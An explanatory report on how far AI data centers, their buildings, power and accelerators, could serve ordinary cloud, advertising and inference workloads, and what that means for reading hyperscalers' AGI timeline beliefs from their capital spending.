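# Fungibility of AI data centers: how far they can serve ordinary cloud and product workloads, and what that implies for reading timeline beliefs from spending

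## What is being built, and why its other uses matter for AI timelines

An AI data center supplies power and cooling to thousands of servers, most of which hold accelerators, chips that do the many simple parallel calculations AI models require. Five American companies, known as hyperscalers, account for most of the spending on these data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They expect close to $800 billion of combined capital expenditure (capex) in 2026, meaning spending on buildings, power equipment, servers and other long-lived assets. Some observers take this as proof that the companies' leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, within a few years. The strength of that evidence depends largely on fungibility, the degree to which capacity built for one kind of computing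 can serve another without losing much value.

Among the people spending the money, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the point most clearly. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held on 29 October, he began with timelines, or beliefs about how soon AGI or superintelligence will arrive. He told stock analysts that some people expect superintelligence (usually meaning AI well beyond human ability) in a few years, and others in five, seven or more. Without picking a side, he argued that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases, then described what the company would do with the capacity if those cases did not come about.

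If superintelligence takes longer, Meta will use the extra computing power in its core business of ranking posts and advertisements, which Zuckerberg described as starved of it. If that business can't use it all, Meta could sell the rest. Outsiders were asking almost every week for computing power or an API service (paid access to a model over the internet), but Meta had not yet agreed to provide either. At worst, the company would slow new construction for a while and grow into what it had already built. Zuckerberg conceded that this would mean "some loss and depreciation", since Meta would have built a couple of years too early.

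Some of these steps have better support than others. For the core business, Meta reported that better recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, its text-based network, by 10%. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, added that the company wished it had more capacity and could use it profitably. For sales to outsiders, Meta had only enquiries. In explaining the growth in 2026 spending, Li also said that the needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's most advanced models, were growing faster than those of the core business. So the fallback was real, but it was not the main purpose. Both speakers were also addressing shareholders, who like to hear that a large investment carries little risk. An executive could have made the same remarks whether they privately expected superintelligence in two years or in fifteen.

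### How much money, and what it buys

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the five companies' capex from regulatory filings and management forecasts. The total was flat in 2022 and 2023, at about $150 billion a year. It rose by half in 2024 and by more than two thirds in 2025, and the forecasts available in June 2026 implied that it would then double.

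Most of those forecasts have since gone up. Amazon raised its plan for 2026 to $220 billion in July and held to it in October (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet now plans $195 billion to $205 billion, according to the financial data company S&P Global (2026). Meta has narrowed its range to $135 billion to $145 billion, which *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes as a slight tweak. Microsoft, the exception, expects about $170 billion for the calendar year (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*), a little under the analysts' figure that Wachter and Wachter used. The table repeats the older forecast for Oracle.

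| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, latest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 795 |

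The latest total, which uses the midpoint of each range, is close to the $790 billion that Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst quoted by Gerut, expects for technology infrastructure in 2026. She expects $1.2 trillion in 2027. Amazon spent $75.9 billion between July and September 2026, according to the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $207 billion that quarter, more than all five companies spent in the whole of 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan. Its highest quarterly spending so far is $51.4 billion.

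For comparison, Wachter and Wachter put the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s at about 1.5% of American GDP in its peak years. Their June forecast of the five companies' spending comes to 2.4%. This ratio is loose because it compares worldwide spending with American GDP, but the gap is wide enough to remain after allowing for that.

The table's totals are less precise than they look. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their figures cover different periods from the others. The companies also define capex differently, particularly in how they treat finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment or a building over several years, much as if it had bought it with a loan. The research group Epoch AI used the companies' filings to count cash purchases and new finance leases the same way for all five. Its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's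 release* gives a 2025 total near half a trillion dollars, compared with $381 billion in the table. The table also omits some builders. By Wachter and Wachter's count, Elon Musk's xAI and four "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, spent about $38 billion more in 2025.

Some of this spending is not for AI. The totals include Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, office buildings, and the ordinary cloud business that these companies ran before the boom. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, though 鲍 reports that most of it goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division. Subtracting all 2022 spending, as a crude estimate of the non-AI share, leaves about $640 billion of the 2026 total for AI. That figure could be too low, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI, or too high, because non-AI spending may have grown since then, as Li told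 analysts it was doing at Meta. It is safer to attribute the increase in spending to AI than the total. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the year to September 2026, and the company attributed this primarily to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

An AI data center's building, grid connection, transformers, backup generators and cooling plant can last for decades. The servers inside have a much shorter useful life, measured in years, and they take the larger share of the spending. S&P Global puts them at around 60% of Alphabet's planned spending, with the other 40% going to data centers and networking. Each AI server holds several accelerators, which are either graphics processing units (GPUs) of the kind Nvidia sells or a company's own design, such as Google's TPU. It also holds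 ordinary processors (CPUs) to direct them and a good deal of fast memory. A dense network joins the servers so that thousands of accelerators can work on one problem.

Short-lived assets made up about three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter to September 2026, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The journalist 陆 reports in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) that these assets are mainly CPUs and GPUs, and that more expensive memory and storage account for part of the spending. The shift matters for fungibility because a chip left idle for three years loses much of what it could have earned, while a half-empty building can still be used later. But some of the short-lived assets are CPUs, which can run almost anything.

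The accelerators do two kinds of work: training, which produces or improves a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model and runs for weeks or months across many accelerators at once. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is why the network is so expensive. An inference request needs only a few accelerators, or a share of one, for a short time, but requests arrive all day from everywhere and customers are waiting for the answers. Customers pay for inference, while training is spending on a future product, so a company that gave up on the next model would want to switch its training machines to inference.

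### Reading beliefs from spending

Economists call the underlying method revealed preference. They infer what people want or believe from what they choose, especially when the choice is expensive. Someone who carries an umbrella under a clear sky, for example, probably expects rain. The choice here is expensive. By Rijo's figures, Alphabet's capex in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 121% of the cash its operations generated. Wachter and Wachter apply the method formally, asking how large a jump in AI productivity would make the investment worth its cost.

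But choices depend on payoffs as well as beliefs. If the umbrella doubles as a walking stick, its owner may carry it every day whatever the forecast, and a passer-by learns nothing about the weather from seeing it. We can infer a company's timeline beliefs from a data center only if we know what it would earn if AGI came late. If it would earn back nearly all of its cost, a company that thought early AGI unlikely would still build it, so the decision to build is weak evidence of the company's beliefs. If it would earn back only a third, a company would build it only if it gave early AGI a real chance or expected an enormous payoff from it.

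Much of the spending may also come from people whose beliefs fall in the wide range between "AGI is close" and "AI is a fad". On the October 2025 call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Zuckerberg how Meta weighed milestones such as AGI against products that earn revenue straight away. Zuckerberg talked almost entirely about products. He said better reasoning would help an assistant, a customer-service agent for businesses, a tool that plans advertising campaigns, and eventually the ranking of people's feeds. Someone can believe all of that, and spend heavily on it, without a firm view on when machines will match people in all areas.

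### Three kinds of fallback use

A fallback use is what the capacity would be used for if AGI did not arrive within the equipment's working life. People often group three fallback uses together as "the cloud" or "existing demand", although they need different machines and have different customers.

Conventional cloud computing means renting out general-purpose servers, storage and databases, mostly on CPUs. It is a large business, but its size is hard to tell from company accounts. AWS's sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier, include both ordinary servers and AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described a cycle in which companies move their data and software to the cloud, this creates demand for AI inference, and inference in turn uses more ordinary computing, storage and networking. If he is right, part of the growth in conventional cloud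 depends on AI selling well, and that part can't be counted on in an AI slump.

Recommendations and advertising are the older commercial use of machine learning. A recommender system predicts which posts, videos, products or ads a person will respond to, and ranks them. The company uses the computing power itself, so its return comes as extra advertising revenue instead of rent. Meta earned $50.1 billion of its $51.2 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 from advertising in its apps. Zuckerberg described Facebook, Instagram and the ads system as running on three giant transformers, the same design that underlies chatbots.

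Existing demand for generative AI, the models that write text and code or make images, fits the equipment best because companies bought much of it for this work. This demand doesn't depend on AGI, only on people continuing to pay for models about as good as today's. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, which Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes to business demand for AI. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply.

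But some of this demand comes from companies that are themselves betting on rapid progress. Herrera reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company, which develops the Claude models, has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's spending on answering customers' requests belongs with the fallback uses. Its spending on training ever larger models may not, since a laboratory would presumably train less if it or its investors stopped expecting large advances. It is hard to separate these kinds of spending in a company's budget. For example, Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses the same sort of machine as Alphabet's cloud customers. In February, Alphabet told analysts that most of the money in its 2026 plan would go to computing for the laboratory and to meeting demand from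 those customers, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026).

The mix also differs by company. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have rented out computers for years and have a sales force and customers for that business. Meta had neither in October 2025, which is why Zuckerberg put the core business ahead of outside sales.

If AGI did not arrive in time, these uses might still earn back much of the cost of this capacity. In that case, an outsider can learn little from the decision to build about when the builders expect AGI. The share of the cost that could be recovered has to be estimated for the whole building programme, not just its first part, because a business that could profitably use another $10 billion of chips may have no use for another $100 billion.

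## Moving buildings, power and servers to conventional cloud computing

The argument that an AI data center will always find a tenant, which people usually make with conventional cloud computing in mind, roughly holds for the land and the power connection but mostly fails for the accelerators, which are the largest single cost. How much a conventional cloud operator could salvage therefore depends on how a site's cost divides among land, power, buildings and servers.

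### What each layer costs, and who else could use it

Industry estimates give the cost of these sites per gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical site at $44 billion per GW of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, construction labor, and mechanical and electrical equipment. A Bernstein Research estimate, reproduced by the blog Techflie (2025), is lower, at $35 billion per GW, of which GPUs make up about 39%. In both estimates, about two thirds of the cost is computing hardware and a third is the facility around it.

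The cost shares for the smaller items are Bernstein's, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on the finance site Investing.com. The shares for the building come from *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, a compilation of estimates by property and data center consultants. The table applies the compilation's percentages to the third of the total that Epoch AI assigns to the facility. The last row is the hardware share left after subtracting the GPUs, network and storage. Because the rows come from different models, they add up to only approximately 100%.

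| Layer | Share of total cost | Working life | Use to a conventional cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, permits and building shell | 5–7% | Land has no limit; buildings 25 years in Microsoft's accounts | As it stands, if the location suits |
| Grid connection, substation, transformers | about 5% for transformers | Decades | As it stands |
| Backup generators and battery systems | about 10% | Decades for generators, less for batteries | As it stands, where the builder installed them |
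| Cooling | 4–6% | Decades | After conversion |
| Fit-out of the halls | 6–8% | Until the next refit | After conversion |
| Network | 9–12% | Years | Partly; much of it is faster than ordinary servers need |
| Storage and separate ordinary servers | 1–1.5% for storage | A few years | As it stands |
| Accelerators | about 39% | A few years | Not at all, apart from some specialized jobs |
| Rest of the AI servers (CPUs, memory, boards) | about 15–20% | A few years | Hardly, while attached to accelerators |

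AI data centers also contain ordinary servers. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for a 400-megawatt (MW) data center. About 360 MW reaches the computing hardware, and 48 MW of that runs standard CPUs and storage. So about an eighth of that 360 MW already goes to machines that any cloud company could rent out immediately.

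Electricity is the scarce resource for a data center site. On an earlier earnings call reported in CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Microsoft's Amy Hood said the company had spent several years short of space or power for its chips, not short of chips. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, an investment newsletter, compares a data center to an old mill whose value lay more in its power connection, pumps and water access than in its walls. Permission to build has also become scarce. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Builds for Two Worlds* (2026) reports that local opposition has delayed or stopped projects across the industry. The same article describes Microsoft's plan to acquire about 3,200 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, as a way to keep its options open on power, cooling and local politics. Bare land like this is highly fungible because Microsoft has not yet committed it to one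 kind of building.

A conventional operator would still pay less for an AI facility than it cost. The consultants estimate that a standard hyperscale site costs $10 million to $12 million per MW, excluding servers. Liquid cooling adds $1.5 million to $2 million, and power distribution for denser racks adds another $1 million to $3 million. So $2.5 billion to $5 billion of the $14 billion per GW is spent on features that ordinary servers don't need. The remaining $9 billion to $11.5 billion, about a fifth to a quarter of the full $44 billion, is a fair first estimate of what conventional cloud computing could take over at close to full value. This estimate assumes a suitable location and working backup power, and some AI sites lack one or the other.

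### Why an accelerator makes a poor web server

A CPU has from a few dozen to a few hundred cores, each able to run a different program. A core uses much of its circuitry to predict which way a program will branch and to keep the data it will need next nearby. Web servers and databases depend on both. A request to an online shop might check a login, look up a basket, apply a discount if the customer qualifies and record an order. Each request takes a few milliseconds, is independent of the others and can follow a different path through the code.

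A GPU devotes its circuitry to arithmetic. Nvidia's chips send each instruction to a group of 32 threads, which run it together on different numbers. If the code branches and half the threads take each path, the chip runs one path and then the other, with half the group idle each time. After a few branches in a row, most of the group is idle. A single web request also contains too little arithmetic to occupy thousands of units, and a CPU has to send the data to the GPU and collect the result every time. Programmers can gather many requests into a batch, as AI services do with questions to a chatbot, but that works because every question goes through the same enormous calculation, and shop orders have no such calculation in common.

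Memory is the other obstacle. A large database needs a lot of memory but doesn't need it to be especially fast, while accelerators have relatively little memory that is very fast. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes racks in which 72 GPUs share 14 terabytes. ChinaTalk's figures imply that such a rack costs about $2.6 million, so a database that filled the shared memory would use about $185,000 of equipment per terabyte. Much of the cost of the chips is for speed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside the processor, makes up 63% of AI chip component costs.

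These racks do contain ordinary processors. Nvidia's GB200 design pairs one CPU with every two GPUs, which gives 36 CPUs to a rack, and a cloud company could in principle leave the GPUs idle and rent out the CPUs. A rack costs $2.6 million, or about $72,000 per CPU. Once the company has bought the rack, that price is sunk, and renting out the CPUs might still be better than earning nothing. But the rack would occupy a position with enough power for 140 kilowatts (kW) of equipment, and somebody else would pay well for that power, so it would make more sense to remove the rack.

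Some conventional workloads suit accelerators because they apply the same operation to many items. Analytics software filters, sorts and joins tables with billions of rows, and a GPU can do this quickly if the storage supplies data fast enough. Scientific and engineering simulations divide air, water or metal into millions of cells and update them all with the same equations. Video processing is similarly repetitive.

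The newest chips are less suited to this work than their speed implies. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, but chip designers have devoted more and more of each chip to the very short numbers that AI models tolerate. The GB300, one of the chips at Microsoft's Atlanta site, is far slower at 64-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's earlier data center chips. Nvidia's training chips have generally had circuits to decode video but not to encode it, and Google designed a separate chip for YouTube's video. Google's TPU and Microsoft's Maia are even more specialized, because they were designed around the matrix multiplications in neural networks and have little other software. The more the hyperscalers replace GPUs with their own chips, the less of the fleet could move even to these jobs.

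The size of this demand is uncertain because the large cloud companies don't publish revenue for it. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella said that Fabric, the company's analytics service, had 44,000 paying customers, but he gave no sales figure. Worldwide spending on supercomputing is tens of billions of dollars a year, and much of that is now for AI as well. The revenue of Azure, Microsoft's whole cloud platform, gives a rough ceiling. It passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). If accelerators could take over work worth a tenth of that, which is probably generous, they would bring in $10 billion a year, while Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion on capex in 2026 alone. This work could keep some older GPUs busy, but it could not fill the capacity added by several years of AI construction.

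### Fairwater: a building designed around its chips

At Microsoft's Fairwater sites, specialization extends well beyond the servers. Microsoft contrasts them with a typical cloud data center, which runs many small, independent jobs such as websites, email and business applications. Fairwater joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network so they can work as one supercomputer. The first site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has three buildings with 1.2 million square feet under roof, on 315 acres. Data Center Frontier reports that Microsoft has committed more than $7 billion there over two phases. A second site, near Atlanta, began operating in October 2025.

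Distance between racks slows such a machine down, so Microsoft packed the racks close together and stacked the halls on two floors to shorten the cables. In Atlanta each rack draws about 140 kW and each row 1,360 kW, or about ten racks to a row, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*. Data centers that do no AI work commonly use 10 kW a rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If Microsoft replaced the ten AI racks with ten ordinary ones, the row would use about 100 kW, or 7% of its available power. Using all of it would take about 136 ordinary racks in a space laid out for ten. Denser CPU racks would use more of the power, but each would have to draw several times the usual 10 kW for the row to come close to using it all.

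Cooling is a smaller problem. Air can't carry away enough heat from racks this dense, so pipes bring cold liquid directly to the chips and return it to a chiller plant, which Microsoft describes as the second largest water-cooled one on the planet. Most ordinary servers are cooled by fans and can't connect to these pipes. The plant could still chill the air for them, but the halls would need air handlers and room for the air to circulate. Microsoft has done the opposite conversion at many of its older data centers, installing heat exchangers to add liquid cooling for AI servers. Part of the Wisconsin site needs no conversion, because about a tenth of the site's capacity is traditional servers that Microsoft cools with outdoor air. The storage systems that supply the GPUs with data are in a separate building and stretch the length of five football fields.

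A lack of backup power is harder to work around. A conventional cloud building has batteries that take over the moment the grid fails, generators that start soon after, and often two separate power feeds to every server. In Atlanta, Microsoft chose a site with a very reliable grid connection and left all three out for the GPUs. The company says the site can reach 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the cost normally associated with 99.9%, or nearly nine hours. A training run can survive an outage because the software regularly saves its progress and resumes from the last copy, but a bank's payment database can't stop in that way. The Atlanta site does have energy storage, which Microsoft says is for smoothing the swings in demand when thousands of GPUs start or stop together.

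Based on Bernstein's cost breakdown, generators and battery systems cost about $3.5 billion per GW at a typical AI site. This is a rough guide to the cost of adding them later, although its generator figure includes turbines, which some sites use as their main source of power. Fairwater's builders avoided this expense, but switching the site to conventional cloud would require it.

Location is less of an obstacle for Fairwater than for many of its rivals, because its Mount Pleasant site, between Milwaukee and Chicago, and its Atlanta site are both near millions of potential users. Fortune (2026) contrasts older data centers, single city buildings of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, with AI campuses in the Texas Hill Country, the Arizona desert and remote parts of Wyoming. A signal in optical fiber takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers and back. People waiting for a chatbot's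 answer wouldn't notice that delay, but a business application that queries its database a hundred times to build one page would take an extra second.

A cloud region also needs more than one site. Providers group several data centers a short distance apart so that if one fails, another already has a current copy of the customer's data. The region that Microsoft opened in Denmark in March 2026 spans three campuses around Copenhagen, and one of the region's purposes, according to Data Center Frontier, is to handle data locally. A campus in the desert can't serve a Danish hospital that must keep its records in Denmark. It could handle backups, archives and overnight analytics, which can be done far from the customer but usually sell for less.

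To fill a Fairwater hall with ordinary servers, Microsoft would have to remove the GPU racks, install air handling, divide the power feeds among many more racks, add batteries and generators, and buy the new servers. Floor space would still run out long before power, since one gigawatt could run 100,000 racks at 10 kW each. It might be cheaper to leave the halls alone and build standard ones next door on the same grid connection. The Wisconsin site has room, since its buildings' floor space equals less than a tenth of its area, and by the consultants' figures the shell and land for a standard data center cost only $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion per GW. Either way, the servers would be a new investment, and Microsoft would need customers for them.

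Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity between April and June 2026, and expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years. To fill all the new capacity, conventional customers would need to use about as much additional capacity as Microsoft's entire earlier fleet, including the part that already ran AI. Conventional cloud could grow enough to fill a few of the new sites, but it seems much less likely to fill all of them within the working life of a server.

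Microsoft says it built Fairwater "with fungibility in mind", but it means that the GPUs can switch between AI jobs, such as training a model from scratch, refining it and generating data for the next one.

### How the spending divides between servers and sites

Since the site is the fungible part, the split of capex between long-lived and short-lived assets helps indicate how much of the spending conventional cloud could recover. Microsoft reports this split each quarter in rough fractions. In the table, the figures for the earliest quarter come from the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), those for the next from Data Center Frontier, and those for the last two from Microsoft's earnings calls.

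| Quarter | Capex, $ billions | Short-lived share | Short-lived, $ billions | Long-lived, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 34.9 | about half | 17 | 17 |
| October–December 2025 | 37.5 | about two thirds | 25 | 13 |
| April–June 2026 | 41.0 | about two thirds | 27 | 14 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.2 | about three quarters | 34 | 11 |

In a year, Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled while its spending on sites fell by about a third. All of the reported growth was in the equipment that is hardest to reuse, but some of the change comes from accounting. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease, for example, used to cover a building's whole expected life, so it counted as a finance lease and was included in capex. It now covers 60% of that life, so more of these leases count as operating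 leases, which capex excludes even though Microsoft still pays for the buildings.

Late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and rising memory and storage prices also distort the latest quarter's figures. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of its spending on short-lived assets went to CPUs, which are among the most fungible equipment in the industry.

Other evidence points the same way, though less dramatically. S&P Global's 60% figure for Alphabet's servers equals about $120 billion of the company's 2026 plan. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of industry spending into $430 billion for computing hardware, $214 billion for physical infrastructure and $72 billion for networks. The firm also says the ratio of equipment to facilities has shifted over time from 50/50 to 66/34. As servers have become more expensive relative to their buildings,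 the share of each dollar that could be recovered through conventional cloud use has shrunk.

Hood sees the same shift as protection. In July 2026, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would cope if the industry had overbuilt. Hood replied that CPUs and GPUs have fairly short lead times, so if demand changes "you just slow down what is, in fact, the largest component". Microsoft can also delay construction, or finish a building and wait before filling it. On the earlier call that CRN reported, she said the company buys short-lived equipment to match the length of customers' contracts.

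This argument works well for money that Microsoft has not yet spent. A finished shell with a grid connection and no servers can still serve most uses, as long as the designers haven't tied it too closely to one kind of rack. The argument doesn't apply to the $34 billion of short-lived assets that the company bought in a single quarter. Matching purchases to contracts reduces some of the risk on those assets, provided the customers can pay. It also suggests that much of Microsoft's chip buying is meant to fill orders over the next few years, whatever its executives think about AGI.

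### Whether AI agents need ordinary processors

In 2026 cloud companies began to describe CPUs as part of the AI boom because of the spread of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using other software. An agent that fixes a bug runs its language model on accelerators to decide what to do, then uses CPUs to open files, search a database, compile the program and run the tests. A chatbot that only answers questions needs much less CPU work. Nadella told analysts in July that for running agents "CPUs are just as important as GPUs".

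Some evidence supports the slogan. S&P Global (2026) found in March that officials at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were all reporting that customers who run AI also use more ordinary cloud services. Revenue from Microsoft's service for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, was growing at 55% a year by June, and growth accelerated again in the following quarter. Microsoft said the number of PostgreSQL customers who also use Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, had grown by 90% in a year.

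GitHub, the Microsoft service where programmers store and review code, shows more directly that AI has created work for ordinary servers. Agents now open more than a third of all pull requests (proposals to change a program) on GitHub, and the number they open has grown sixfold in six months. Storing code and tracking changes to it is conventional computing, and Microsoft is adding capacity and rebuilding the core of the system to keep up.

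Azure's sales suggest that the effect is large enough to matter financially. Revenue grew by 48% in the quarter to September 2026, which Hood attributed to Foundry and better use of CPUs. Engineers had found underused CPU capacity, and customers quickly took it up. Hood expects capex to accelerate in the first half of 2027, primarily because of CPUs and GPUs.

The claim that agents increase CPU demand seems well supported, but the size of the effect is still a guess. All of the evidence comes from companies that sell both kinds of computing, and none of them has published a figure for how much CPU demand agents cause. Some of the growth must come from businesses that are still moving their old systems to the cloud. Price rises also inflate the planned spending, because Hood's figure for CPUs includes the higher cost of memory and storage. The underused capacity is ambiguous evidence, because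 customers wanted it once Microsoft offered it, but until mid-2026 the company was not fully using some of its ordinary servers.

If agents keep raising demand for CPUs, sites with power will become more valuable to conventional operators, and a company that has built too many AI halls could use more of its remaining land and electricity. Like other demand for today's AI, this demand doesn't depend on AGI, but it would shrink in an AI slump, when the owner would most need another use for the site.

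## Moving training clusters to everyday use of AI models

Microsoft's narrower claim that Fairwater's GPUs can switch between AI jobs is much more plausible than the idea of filling the halls with web servers. A cluster built for training can answer users' requests with the same chips in the same racks. It is less efficient at this than a machine designed to serve requests, but the lost efficiency costs much less than replacing the servers would. Demand limits redeployment more than efficiency does, because a company can only redeploy as much capacity as people will pay to use.

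### What a large training run needs

A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is modest in size by current standards. To train it, engineers divide the GPUs into groups, each holding a full copy. At every step, each group processes different text, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position, and calculates how every parameter should change to improve the predictions. The groups then average their results over the network and apply the same change to every copy. No group can start the next step until it has the average, so one slow link or broken chip can hold up the whole run.

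The usual training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores a history of past changes as well as the parameter. That comes to 1.6 terabytes here, slightly more than eight of Fairwater's GPUs can hold. If each group fills a rack of 72 GPUs, every GPU must send and receive about 5.6 gigabytes to complete the average. Microsoft gives each GPU an 800-gigabit-per-second connection, which could carry this in about 0.06 seconds. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would need 4.5 seconds, and the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting.

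This is why the network at these sites is so large. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive said the Atlanta building had about five million network connections. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI division, compared the building's optical equipment to that of the entire Azure cloud two and a half years earlier.

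### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user gives the same model a 10,000-token document and asks for a 500-token summary. Ordinary processors first check the account, find a server with room and convert the text into tokens.

A GPU then processes all the prompt's tokens together, since the whole text is available. Each token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the prompt takes about 2 quadrillion operations. The GB200 GPUs at Fairwater can each perform about 5 quadrillion a second on 8-bit numbers, so one running at full speed would take 0.4 seconds. Like training, this stage involves a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. The GPU also saves intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. For this prompt, they might fill a gigabyte.

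Writing the answer is slower because each new token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory again for every token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which the chip reads in 12.5 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

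Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces one token for each user. Memory limits the number of users. The GPU has about 190 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 90 users with a gigabyte of saved results each after the model is loaded. The GPU must read those results as well as the parameters, so producing one token for every user takes about 24 milliseconds. Each user gets 42 tokens a second, and the GPU produces about 3,800 in total. The summary takes 12 seconds to write, and the arithmetic circuits are still idle about 85% of the time.

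Sending the finished text uses very little of the network's capacity. At roughly four characters per token, the chip's whole output is about 15 kilobytes a second, on a connection that can carry 100 gigabytes a second. Larger models require more communication because they don't fit on one GPU, and the chips that share them must exchange results for every token. Those exchanges mostly use the very fast links inside a rack.

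| Part of the cluster | Training | Reading a prompt | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuits | Busy | Busy | Mostly idle |
| Memory bandwidth | Busy | Partly used | At its limit |
| Memory capacity | Full | Partly used | Full |
| Links inside a rack | Busy | Busy if the model spans several GPUs | Busy if the model spans several GPUs |
| Network between racks | Busy at every step | Nearly idle | Nearly idle, except with the largest models |
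| CPUs | Supply data | Prepare the request | Send the text and run any tools |

### What a training cluster loses when it serves users

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has trained and served models on the same type of chip, Nvidia's H800. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model put training at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second for each GPU. In early 2025 it released figures for one day of serving users with V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size. The GPUs that generated the answers each produced about 1,850 tokens per second. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token, so each GPU did about 40% as much arithmetic per second when generating answers as when training.

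The same figures show that this can still be profitable when users pay. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 GPUs that day to read 608 billion tokens and write 168 billion. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost $87,072, or about 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of reading. R1's list price was $2.19 per million tokens written, plus a charge for reading. DeepSeek's actual income was much lower than those prices imply, because many people used its chatbot for free.

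Better software would also help a redeployed training cluster serve more tokens. Nadella told Patel that software improvements had raised the tokens Microsoft gets per dollar and per watt from a given family of GPT models by five or ten times, and perhaps 40 times in some cases.

A training chip has less memory bandwidth and more arithmetic capacity than a chip designed for writing answers would have. This puts it at a lasting disadvantage, because the manufacturer mounts the memory right beside the processor and an owner can't add more. High memory prices reduce the disadvantage by making a replacement more expensive. According to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), inflated prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for the year.

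The network accounts for 9–12% of a typical site's cost, so an owner who switches a cluster from training to serving users could waste at most that share on it. Large models also use some of the network when serving users. DeepSeek's system, for example, spread each copy of the model over 144 GPUs in 18 servers when writing answers. Some operators also read prompts on one set of GPUs and write answers on another, so they have to move the results saved from each user's prompt between the two. At Fairwater's speeds, moving a gigabyte would take about a hundredth of a second.

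Distance alone hardly affects a chatbot, but the law can rule out a remote site. Nadella cited the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's arrangement for keeping European customers' data in Europe, as a reason the company can't simply send their requests to Texas, even when nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. He also wanted storage and databases near the accelerators, because an AI agent may access them many times during a task.

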